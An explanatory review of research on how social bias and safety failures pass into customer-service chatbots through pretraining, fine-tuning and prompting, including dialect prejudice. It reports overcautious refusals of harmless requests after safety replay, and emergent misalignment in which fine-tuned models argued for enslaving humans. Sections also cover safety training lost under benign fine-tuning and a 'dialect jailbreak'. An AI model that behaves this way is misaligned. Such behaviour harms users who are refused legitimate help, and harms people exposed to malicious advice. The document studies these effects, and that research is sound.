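Suppose that an airline trains a model on its past decisions so that it can choose which complaints to answer. The model sees only the text, and the employees had reacted only to pictures, so it might seem that the model has no bias to learn. It could still learn one if some ways of writing are more common among Black customers. Take Rui's reply rates and, for simplicity, assume that all the other customers are white. The reply rate for a given style of writing is then

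49.5% − 4.72 points × (share of customers with that style who are Black)

If 80% of the people who use one style are Black, the past reply rate for that style is 45.7%. If 5% of those who use another style are Black, the rate is 49.3%. A model that learns to predict past decisions will therefore tend to rank complaints in the first style lower, although no employee objected to the style. It would do so even when the customer had no profile picture, although the staff had treated such customers equally. The effect would probably be small in practice. One short complaint reveals much less about its author than 2,000 tweets, so few styles would differ as much as these two.

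A model that only writes replies would learn less from the airlines' behaviour. Unanswered complaints have no reply for the model to imitate, so they usually drop out of the training data. The remaining examples would include somewhat fewer complaints from Black customers, but they would not show that staff had ignored the others.

Differences in the replies matter more here. Suppose that, for the same complaint, staff offer a voucher to 55% of customers with typically white names and 45% of those with typically Black names, and that every reply is courteous. The training data pairs each complaint, including the customer's name, with the employee's reply. As with hostile words in web text, the model's probability of offering a voucher moves towards 55% for the first group and 45% for the second.

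If the chatbot draws its replies at random from these probabilities, it reproduces the 10-point gap. If it always chooses the likelier reply, everyone in the first group gets a voucher and nobody in the second does. The bias is visible only when somebody compares replies across customers, so a toxicity filter would miss it. Deleting names would weaken the link, but an address or writing style could partly replace them.

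This account is an inference from how imitation training works. The airline, public-office and hotel studies observed people, and none of them trained a model on the replies. A real chatbot also starts from a model that has its own biases, which could widen or narrow the gap.

*The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes chatbots that picked up other habits from support transcripts. They apologise by reflex, offer credits they have no authority to grant and claim to have passed a case to a queue that doesn't exist for them. The post's explanation is that transcripts record what an employee wrote but omit much of what the employee knew, such as how long the queue was that day. The customer's profile picture could be another detail the transcript omits.

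The post contains no measurements and doesn't discuss social bias, so it can suggest what to investigate but isn't evidence. It describes a testing problem that would also apply to bias. If a company grades its chatbot on whether each reply resembles what an employee would have written, replies that repeat employees' biases will be marked correct.

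## Experiments that follow bias through fine-tuning

A model already has biases from web text before a company starts adapting it, and fine-tuning on support transcripts can add more. In most of the experiments, the biases from web text survive fine-tuning, often at a somewhat lower level, although a large set of fine-tuning data can matter more than the base model. Fine-tuning can also weaken the developer's safety training, even when the new data is harmless.

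### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the theory that social biases from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in hidden words and can't hold a conversation. They fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations, using more than 400,000 online biographies, and separately to identify toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

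Both fine-tuned models were biased. Steed and colleagues deleted the pronouns from biographies before the occupation model read them, but it still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original text used "he" as when it used "she". The toxicity model tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people.

Steed and colleagues tested whether these biases came from pretraining by changing the base model. When they removed the part of RoBERTa's word vectors that best captured bias, the surgeons' gap stayed at about 1.3 however strongly they applied the correction. They also fine-tuned a model from random weights, with no pretraining. It was less accurate, but its biases across 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. It was trained only on the biographies, so it must have learned its biases from them. Pretraining mattered more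 in the toxicity task, where the correlation was 0.64. Without pretraining, the typical bias in that task shrank a little, but the largest biases did not.

A regression supported the same conclusion. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this relative rate.

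Balancing its own data may not be enough for a company to remove these biases. Steed and colleagues also tried evening out the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, and the biases hardly changed. They suggest that the counts are only a rough proxy for what the model learns. A female surgeon's biography may also describe her work in different words from a man's, and balancing the numbers doesn't change those words. Deleting the names of groups from the Wikipedia comments seemed to help only when the model had not been pretrained, so pretraining contributes something that simple edits to the fine-tuning data can't remove.

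*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reported better results from correcting a model in advance. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with an added objective that reduced bias, replaced its final layer, and fine-tuned it again on another task without that objective. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because the correction was itself a round of fine-tuning, which they also found can partly overwrite earlier biases.

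A company can learn little from either study about a modern support agent. Training on 400,000 labelled examples can replace what a classifier learned earlier, whereas many companies give their chatbot only a page of instructions.

### Bias before and after a prompt

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested models adapted by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The team, mostly from Apple, used the chat versions of four open models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They suspected that earlier studies had contradicted each other partly because those studies measured bias differently before and after adaptation, so the team designed a measure that works for both.

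Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the pronoun has to mean the housekeeper. Half of the sentences have a right answer like this one, and the other half are ambiguous. To measure bias before prompting, Sivakumar and colleagues checked which occupation the model thought more probable as the next words. To measure it afterwards, they put the sentence in a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three worked examples. The bias for each occupation is

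% of times the model picks it when the pronoun is male − % when the pronoun is female

A positive score means the model treats the job as male, and a negative score means it treats the job as female. The overall score is the average absolute value of these scores across 40 occupations.

| Model | Next words only | Question alone | Question with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
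| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | (omitted) | 29.2 |

(Sivakumar and colleagues print the same results for Mistral and the smaller Llama in the question-alone test, digit for digit. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the table omits Mistral's.)

Prompting lowered the overall score, but the occupations stayed in roughly the same order. In every model, their scores before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues also used a question-answering test that covers other kinds of bias, and found correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for social class, but as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

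These correlations are less surprising because the same weights produced both sets of answers. Comparing base models with their chat versions is more informative, since their weights differ, and Sivakumar and colleagues did this for two of the four models. The correlation was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, while the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

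### How bias can fall while the correlation stays high

Suppose that a base model scores +60 for carpenters, +10 for cooks and −50 for nurses, and that post-training halves all three. The average size of the bias falls from 40 to 20. The correlation between the old and new scores is still exactly 1, because Pearson's correlation, the measure used here, is unaffected by a change of scale:

correlation(x, ax + b) = 1 for any positive a

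A correlation near 1 therefore means that the model still has the same stereotypes in the same order, but it does not measure their strength, which affects customers. The correlation is useful for testing the chatbot, because the occupations with the worst scores in the base model are likely to have the worst scores in the finished model.

In the real models, post-training removed about a sixth of the bias in Mistral and a twentieth in Falcon. These figures may overstate its effect, because a model that handles grammar better will make fewer biased mistakes on sentences with a right answer, regardless of what it has learned about gender. On ambiguous sentences, where grammar doesn't determine the answer, Mistral's bias fell from 52.3 to 45.7, while Falcon's rose slightly, from 38.0 to 39.7.

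Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. The base model's stereotypes may have survived post-training, or the model may have learned the same stereotypes again from the post-training data. Either would produce a high correlation.

### Prompts that were meant to reduce bias

Since many companies can change only the prompt, Sivakumar and colleagues tried several published ways of prompting a model to be fairer, and added one of their own. These are the results for Llama 3 8B without worked examples:

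| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Added instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Model reconsiders its answer | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, real terms afterwards | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes, stated about "most" people | 9.3 | −0.47 |
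| Reversed stereotypes, stated about "all" people | 18.1 | −0.62 |

The plain instruction, the one a company is most likely to write, barely helped. Asking the model to examine itself made the bias slightly worse. Using neutral placeholders worked well on this model, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three. Telling the model that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, which no company would put in its instructions, also cut the bias sharply. It did so by making the model lean the opposite way, as the negative correlations indicate. With the "all" version, the model became better at sentences that contradict stereotypes than at sentences that fit them.

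Worked examples had a slightly larger effect. After 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes and featured the most biased occupations, the small Llama's score fell to 15.1, but the correlation was still 0.91. Such examples take up a lot of space in the prompt, and the company would first have to know which occupations to include.

### Moving a correction from one model to another

A different kind of experiment gives better evidence that a chat model keeps its base model's biases. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a bias correction using only the base model, then added the resulting weight changes to the chat version. If post-training had replaced the base model's stereotypes with new ones stored elsewhere in the weights, the correction should have done little.

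Unlearning means training a model to lose something it has learned without starting again. Liu and colleagues trained on StereoSet's pairs of stereotyped and contradicting sentences. The training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

total = α₁ × forgetting + α₂ × retention + α₃ × drift

The forgetting penalty falls as the stereotyped sentences become less probable, and the retention penalty falls as the contradicting sentences become more probable. The drift penalty grows when the model changes its predictions about unrelated text. If the model starts to rate the contradicting sentences as more probable than the stereotyped ones for some type of bias, the program swaps the two sets so that the stereotype doesn't reverse. Without the retention penalty, GPT-2 Large scored 58 instead of 93 on a test of whether it rates meaningful sentences as more probable than irrelevant ones.

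These are the chat models' StereoSet scores, where 50 is neutral.

| Chat model | No correction | Correction from the base model | Correction trained on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 50.8 | 48.4 |

The borrowed correction removed most of the bias, and the models' scores on other language tasks barely changed. The uncorrected base models scored 65.2 and 67.7, almost the same as the chat versions, so by this measure post-training had hardly any effect on stereotyping. This fits Yahia and colleagues' results for other open models.

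Liu and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify these biases, so models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be "essentially unbiased". They did not test this, since they never fine-tuned a corrected base model on a company's data. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Steed and colleagues' finding that a model with no pretraining learned its biases from the fine-tuning data. Most of the evidence that the corrections work comes from the same benchmark used to make them, although they also worked on CrowS-Pairs. In a question-answering test, the corrected chat models became less biased, but they still relied on stereotypes more when the question gave them too little information to answer.

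### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The cleanest way to separate the effects of the base model from those of its later training is to train different base models on the same fine-tuning sets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had post-trained them on different sets of instructions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both sets, running each combination three times with different random seeds, and called the method cross-tuning.

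The researchers studied cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement, rather than social biases. In the framing effect, for example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate. Only a few of the 32 biases they studied, such as stereotyping, concern social groups. Each fine-tuned model has a score from −1 to 1 for each bias, so the researchers could check which models had similar sets of scores.

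Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues compared the groupings using a silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit and values near 0 mean hardly any. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. Even the grouping by base was loose, and much of the variation had some other cause. The same ranking appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

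The two main models differ in design as well as in their pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues also used a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, which may have given the new data less influence than full training would. (The Llama 2 and Mistral versions had full training, which makes this less of a worry.)

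Companies that test only a base model may miss some of its biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured how far a conclusion's believability swayed models when they judged valid arguments. Both base models scored close to zero. After their usual post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their base model. The tendency apparently came from pretraining but became visible only after fine-tuning. It seems possible that social biases behave this way too, but nobody has shown it.

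The fine-tuning data can also change when a stereotype appears. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) examines text with mistakes typical of second-language writers. As the number of mistakes grew, Llama 3.1 8B gave more biased answers, probably because the text was harder to interpret and the model relied on stereotypes instead. Fine-tuning on clean reasoning puzzles didn't stop this, but fine-tuning on the same puzzles with mistakes added to the questions stopped the increase on one bias test and reduced it on another. This is one of the few results here that a support team could use fairly directly, because its old transcripts already contain customers' mistakes. Correcting the transcripts' spelling and grammar before training may make them less useful for this.

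### Bias that the answers may not reveal

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside three chat models for signs of bias that their answers might hide. The models were two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and again while it read sentences by beginners. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *e*, that represents expertise. For any later message with internal activity *h*, the score

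h · e / |e|

measures how much of an expert the model takes the user to be.

They then gave the models questions from 20 occupations and added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise score shifted with the user's gender, race and income. The reading level of the answers mostly stayed the same across gender and race but changed with income in all three models. The income effect on reading level is the most relevant result for customer service, because customers often mention money problems when they ask about a bill.

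The evidence on race and gender is shaky. Fuentes and Mueller describe such shifts in their text but report in a caption that they observed no significant differences between these groups. The shifts also don't follow the usual stereotypes, since the larger Gemma model rated Black, Hispanic and low-income users as relatively expert.

In a second test, the models read 111 CVs for an IT job under names that suggested different races and genders, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The rates changed a lot when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity along the expertise direction. The smaller Gemma normally hired 50% of candidates, but it hired 75% when pushed upwards and 25% when pushed downwards. The internal estimate can therefore affect decisions, even if the ordinary differences between groups were too small to do so here. Fuentes and Mueller suggest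 that later fine-tuning could make such hidden differences show up in the models' behaviour, but they didn't test this. They also had no base models for comparison, so they can't say whether the differences come from web text.

### Harmless data and the loss of safety training

The brain-rot experiments showed that further training can weaken a chat model's safety training, and ordinary company data can do this too. A company's examples might show the model how to explain an invoice or write a product description. None of them reinforces refusing harmful requests, and training on them changes some of the weights that those refusals depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it affects other skills in the same way.

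In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned separate copies on ordinary tasks. They sent each copy harmful requests from three standard test sets and counted the unsafe answers. They also tried replay, which mixes in a few hundred of the old safety examples during fine-tuning and keeps the model's responses to them close to the original ones.

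| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers with replay |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Programming tasks | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% |

Fine-tuning on maths problems did ten times as much damage as fine-tuning on film reviews, which would be hard to guess in advance. Llama Guard 3 classified the responses, and it raised many false alarms in Mendu and colleagues' tests, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the gap between the columns is too large for false alarms to explain.

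Replay had modest drawbacks. The model's maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. In a harder test with contaminated data, models with replay also refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a support chat, such a model might refuse a customer who asks how to kill a frozen app.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment many times to see how much the results vary. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and Mistral 7B on two popular collections of everyday questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, changing only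 the random numbers used in training moved the share from 73% to 82%. A company that tests one fine-tuned model once could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human answers with answers the Llama model had written, the loss of safety was much smaller. This suggests that the damage comes from the unfamiliar content or style of the new data rather than from fine-tuning itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini behaved very differently from the open models, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after customers' fine-tuning.

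The damage may also appear late in fine-tuning, so an early check could miss most of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned the more recent Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked a safety score during training. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1.

### Refusing is not the same as treating people fairly

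Most of this research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only loosely related to social bias. A shop's customers rarely ask its chatbot for a racist joke, and a chatbot that would write one might still give every customer the same help with a refund. A chatbot that refuses every offensive request could still offer vouchers more often to people with some names than with others.

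Fraser and colleagues came closest to connecting the two. For requests for hate speech, they scored the toxicity of the replies as well as counting refusals. Fine-tuning on one of the two datasets raised the average toxicity of Mistral's replies and made some extremely toxic. After the same fine-tuning, the small Llama fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. Some of the replies counted as fulfilling a request were harmless because they were off topic. Results also varied by chance. When asked twice to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model criticised the user for xenophobia the first time and called the students an enemy the second.

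Sivakumar and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much social bias could return if a company's fine-tuning undid the developer's post-training. Mistral's gender bias would rise from 34 to 41, the level of its base model, and Falcon's from 29 to 31. These increases are small compared with the jumps in unsafe answers because post-training had removed little of the bias. These estimates assume that fine-tuning adds no bias of its own, and none of these studies measured the change directly. Dialect prejudice, covered in the next section, might follow a different pattern.

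### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. A model fine-tuned on insecure code began to argue for enslaving humans and to give malicious advice about matters unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by training on subtly bad medical, legal and financial advice, which is closer to what a careless company might have in its files.

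Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. Depending on the model and subject, between 17% and 35% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned after the harmful advice, compared with at most 0.5% after the good advice. The difference therefore came from the quality of the advice, as specialising in medicine or law was not enough to cause the misalignment.

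One explanation is that bad advice in the fine-tuning data makes the model more likely to act as the kind of character who would give it. Web text is full of villains, trolls and con artists, and a model learns to represent how they talk when it is pretrained to predict that text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for these representations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler features. One feature, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", was especially active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect.

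The damage was also fairly easy to reverse with further fine-tuning on a small amount of good data, even when that data was unrelated to the original problem. The toxic persona feature sometimes showed the problem before the model's answers did, but a company that rents a model through a website can't see the model's internal activity.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models, including ones for sarcasm and manipulation. Features linked to refusals, empathy and the role of an assistant became weaker. Most of these features have little to do with social bias. One partial exception was a feature in Gemma 2 that, when strengthened, made the model lecture people on how men and women ought to behave.

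The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin for the features, though the developers haven't published their training data and the documents came from a substitute corpus. Fine-tuning models on the documents themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once another language model had turned it into questions and answers. The form or wording of the examples seems to matter as well as their subject.

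According to Vetter and colleagues, a language model had written every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. None of these experiments used support conversations, so human transcripts in which staff talk customers out of refunds they are owed may or may not have the same effect. Companies that are short of transcripts sometimes have a language model invent them, and those conversations are much more like the datasets that caused misalignment.

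## Dialect prejudice in models trained to avoid racism

Researchers call a bias overt when it appears after a prompt names a social group, and covert when the prompt only implies the group, for example through the writer's dialect. Post-training can greatly reduce overt bias while leaving covert bias in place. In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the adjectives the models linked most strongly to Black people were all positive, such as "brilliant". When the prompt instead quoted a message in African American English, the adjectives they linked most strongly to its writer were all negative, such as "lazy".

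Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) reported this contrast in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. The study compared African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with Standard American English, the variety that schools and employers expect. African American English has its own grammar. "She be working", for instance, means that she usually works. The study tested ten versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These twelve models are old by now, and none was a customer-service chatbot.

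### Two versions of the same message

Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which researchers play people the same message in two accents and ask them about the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version separately into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various next words. These covert tests did not mention race.

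They also ran an unpaired test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This is more realistic, because people who write differently often write about different things too, but the topic can then affect the result.

For the paired tweets, each word gets an association score:

score = average over all pairs of ln(probability after the African American English version / probability after the Standard version)

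A positive score means that the model links the word more strongly to African American English. Here is the calculation for the word "lazy" on two invented pairs:

| Pair | After African American English | After Standard English | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He be late on Mondays" / "He is usually late on Mondays" | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| "They ain't home yet" / "They aren't home yet" | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.75 | −0.29 |

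The logarithms 0.69 and −0.29 average 0.20, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.22, so "lazy" is typically 22% more probable after the African American English version. Using ratios stops common words from dominating the results, and using logarithms lets a doubling in one pair cancel a halving in another. The score doesn't show how often a chatbot would write "lazy", which remains very unlikely after all four sentences in this example.

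### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The people surveyed had also chosen some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", but the models' strongest associations were all negative.

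Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are worse than any that researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is a little unfair because the people in the surveys were describing a named group, while the models were describing the writers of particular tweets. People might also have been harsher if they had judged the same tweets instead of filling in a questionnaire about race.

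The models linked African American English least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Occupations more strongly linked with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-3.5, which mainly linked the dialect with music and entertainment.

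In the criminal tests, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" for 68.7% of the statements in African American English and 62.1% of those in Standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English statements and 22.8% of the Standard English ones. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives separate figures for each model. GPT-4 had one of the larger gaps in convictions, 49.8% against 35.3%, while the largest version of GPT-2 had no gap.

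The choices were forced, because the researchers compared the probabilities of two words and a model could not answer that a tweet proves nothing. They did not ask for written verdicts, partly because some models would have needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. An ordinary user who asked GPT-4 for a death sentence might well have got a refusal. The results therefore reveal a leaning inside the model, which would matter most where software turns that leaning directly into decisions, such as when a company has a model score refund claims for likely fraud.

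### Model size and human feedback

Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. This counts against the idea that the models judge people who write in the dialect harshly because they can't understand it.

Hofmann and colleagues studied human feedback, the stage of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers, by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They measured stereotype strength as the average association score of the stereotypical adjectives from 1933 minus that of the other adjectives. They also measured how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

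| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Overt favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the overt measures changed by more than chance could explain. The gap between overt and covert bias grew because overt bias fell. This comparison doesn't establish the researchers' claim, made in their discussion, that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice.

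OpenAI may also have changed other things between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They applied three preference-training methods to the base version of Llama 3 8B, using a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert bias much, but overt bias was easier to shift.

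In their figures for one of the methods, direct preference optimization, the adjectives' association scores on the paired tweets all rose by a similar amount (0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031), so the adjectives stayed in nearly the same order. When the prompt named a race, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.232, so some adjectives moved much more than others. But the standard deviation was almost as large for the unpaired tweets, at 0.201, so the evidence that covert bias resists training is clearest for the paired tweets.

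Llama 3's covert bias also looked different from the older models'. It linked both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard English. The job results were closer to the earlier findings. On unpaired tweets, almost every model Barnhart and colleagues tested linked African American English to less prestigious work.

### What else differs between the paired tweets

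The paired test requires the two versions to differ only in dialect, but Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that they differ in other ways too. Crowd workers wrote the Standard English versions and were told to expand acronyms such as "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, so the translations are more formal than the originals. The workers were also told to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but they often deleted them. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation.

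This is a serious objection, because a model might link a tweet full of swearing with "rude" and "aggressive" whoever wrote it. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the original tweets with ordinary tweets by other people, which are likely to be about as informal. Hofmann and colleagues had already used tweets from that same collection in their unpaired test, and the preprint reports the two tests separately:

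| Judgment | Paired: African American English / Standard | Unpaired: African American English / Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 67.6% / 59.1% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| Sentenced to death | 27.3% / 24.3% | 28.4% / 19.9% |
| Low IQ | 65.2% / 60.5% | 70.7% / 59.9% |

Without the translations, the gap in convictions shrinks from 8.5 points to 2.7, but the other two gaps more than double. Overly formal translations therefore can't explain the whole effect. The unpaired tweets have a different weakness, because their topics differ and their writers may also swear at different rates.

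The preprint, which predates the objection, also contains a test with much cleaner pairs. The researchers took eight features of African American English and built short phrases that differed in only one of them, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". None of the features involves swearing or emoticons. All eight raised the strength of the 1933 stereotypes, with values from 0.013 for leaving the "s" off "she sings" to 0.111 for the habitual "be". Some of the pairs still differ in formality, such as "ain't" and "isn't", but "she finna help" and "she's gonna help" are both informal, and the stereotype strength for that pair was 0.070.

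In another test, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted and swapped letters and words in the Standard English tweets. The altered tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, about half the 0.097 for the African American English tweets. The appearance of sloppy writing may therefore account for part of the original result, though some of the random errors resemble the dialect. An invented error that doesn't occur in African American English, "he am going", had no effect. Appalachian English, tested on a different set of texts, evoked the same stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English did, and Indian English did not evoke them to a significant extent.

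Together, these tests make it hard to attribute the whole effect to swearing and punctuation. But the strongest evidence, from the single-feature, random-error and other-dialect tests, covers only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which nobody would use in a chatbot today.

### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models gave worse ratings to the African American English versions of the tweets, and the differences generally grew when a prompt included both versions of a tweet.

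The side-by-side result matters for companies that use a model to rank people or messages, such as to decide which complaints a human should read first. A chatbot that talks to one customer at a time doesn't make such comparisons. The study also used the same disputed pairs, and seeing both versions together makes a missing swear word easier to notice, as well as a difference in grammar.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that overt bias is weaker, but the earlier overt test named a race and supplied no tweet. Here the models saw both the tweet and the label, so the label could draw more attention to the dialect. Training against overt racism may have made models more careful with the word "Black" than with the name of a dialect.

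Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the Standard version had received. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but did not consistently narrow it when they compared tweets side by side.

### Real conversations before a question

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B in a setting closer to normal chatbot use than judging a stranger's tweet. The study took about 8,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, with information about each person's background, and added the same new question to the end of each. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

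Both models changed their answers with the user's identity in all five areas. Llama 3 responded differently to Black and white users on a little under half of the medical questions. That share would probably be lower for typical questions, because the researchers had picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Both models also recommended lower salaries to non-white users, but the largest average gap was just over $400 a year.

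The direction of the bias also varied. The models were more likely to advise most non-white groups to see a doctor, and Qwen3 gave Black users legally favourable answers more often than white users. On government benefits, both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified.

These results can't isolate the effect of dialect. Some users may have stated their race or gender in conversation, and different groups may have raised different subjects. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so African American English probably had little effect. The study is still useful for customer service because a support chatbot also receives the customer's earlier messages with each question, and those messages can affect the answer even when they are unrelated to the question.

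### Saying who you are and sounding like it

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating a user's identity with writing in a dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some versions of the request began with a profile of the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others omitted the profile and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or Standard English.

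Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, while Qwen never refused. Refusals were far rarer when the user wrote in a dialect without stating an identity, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". Their counts suggest that the difference came from the stated profiles, because African American English alone drew slightly more evasive replies than Standard English. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the stated Black profile, 116 to the instruction in African American English and 95 to the Standard English instruction with no profile. The stated white and Singaporean profiles also drew many evasive replies.

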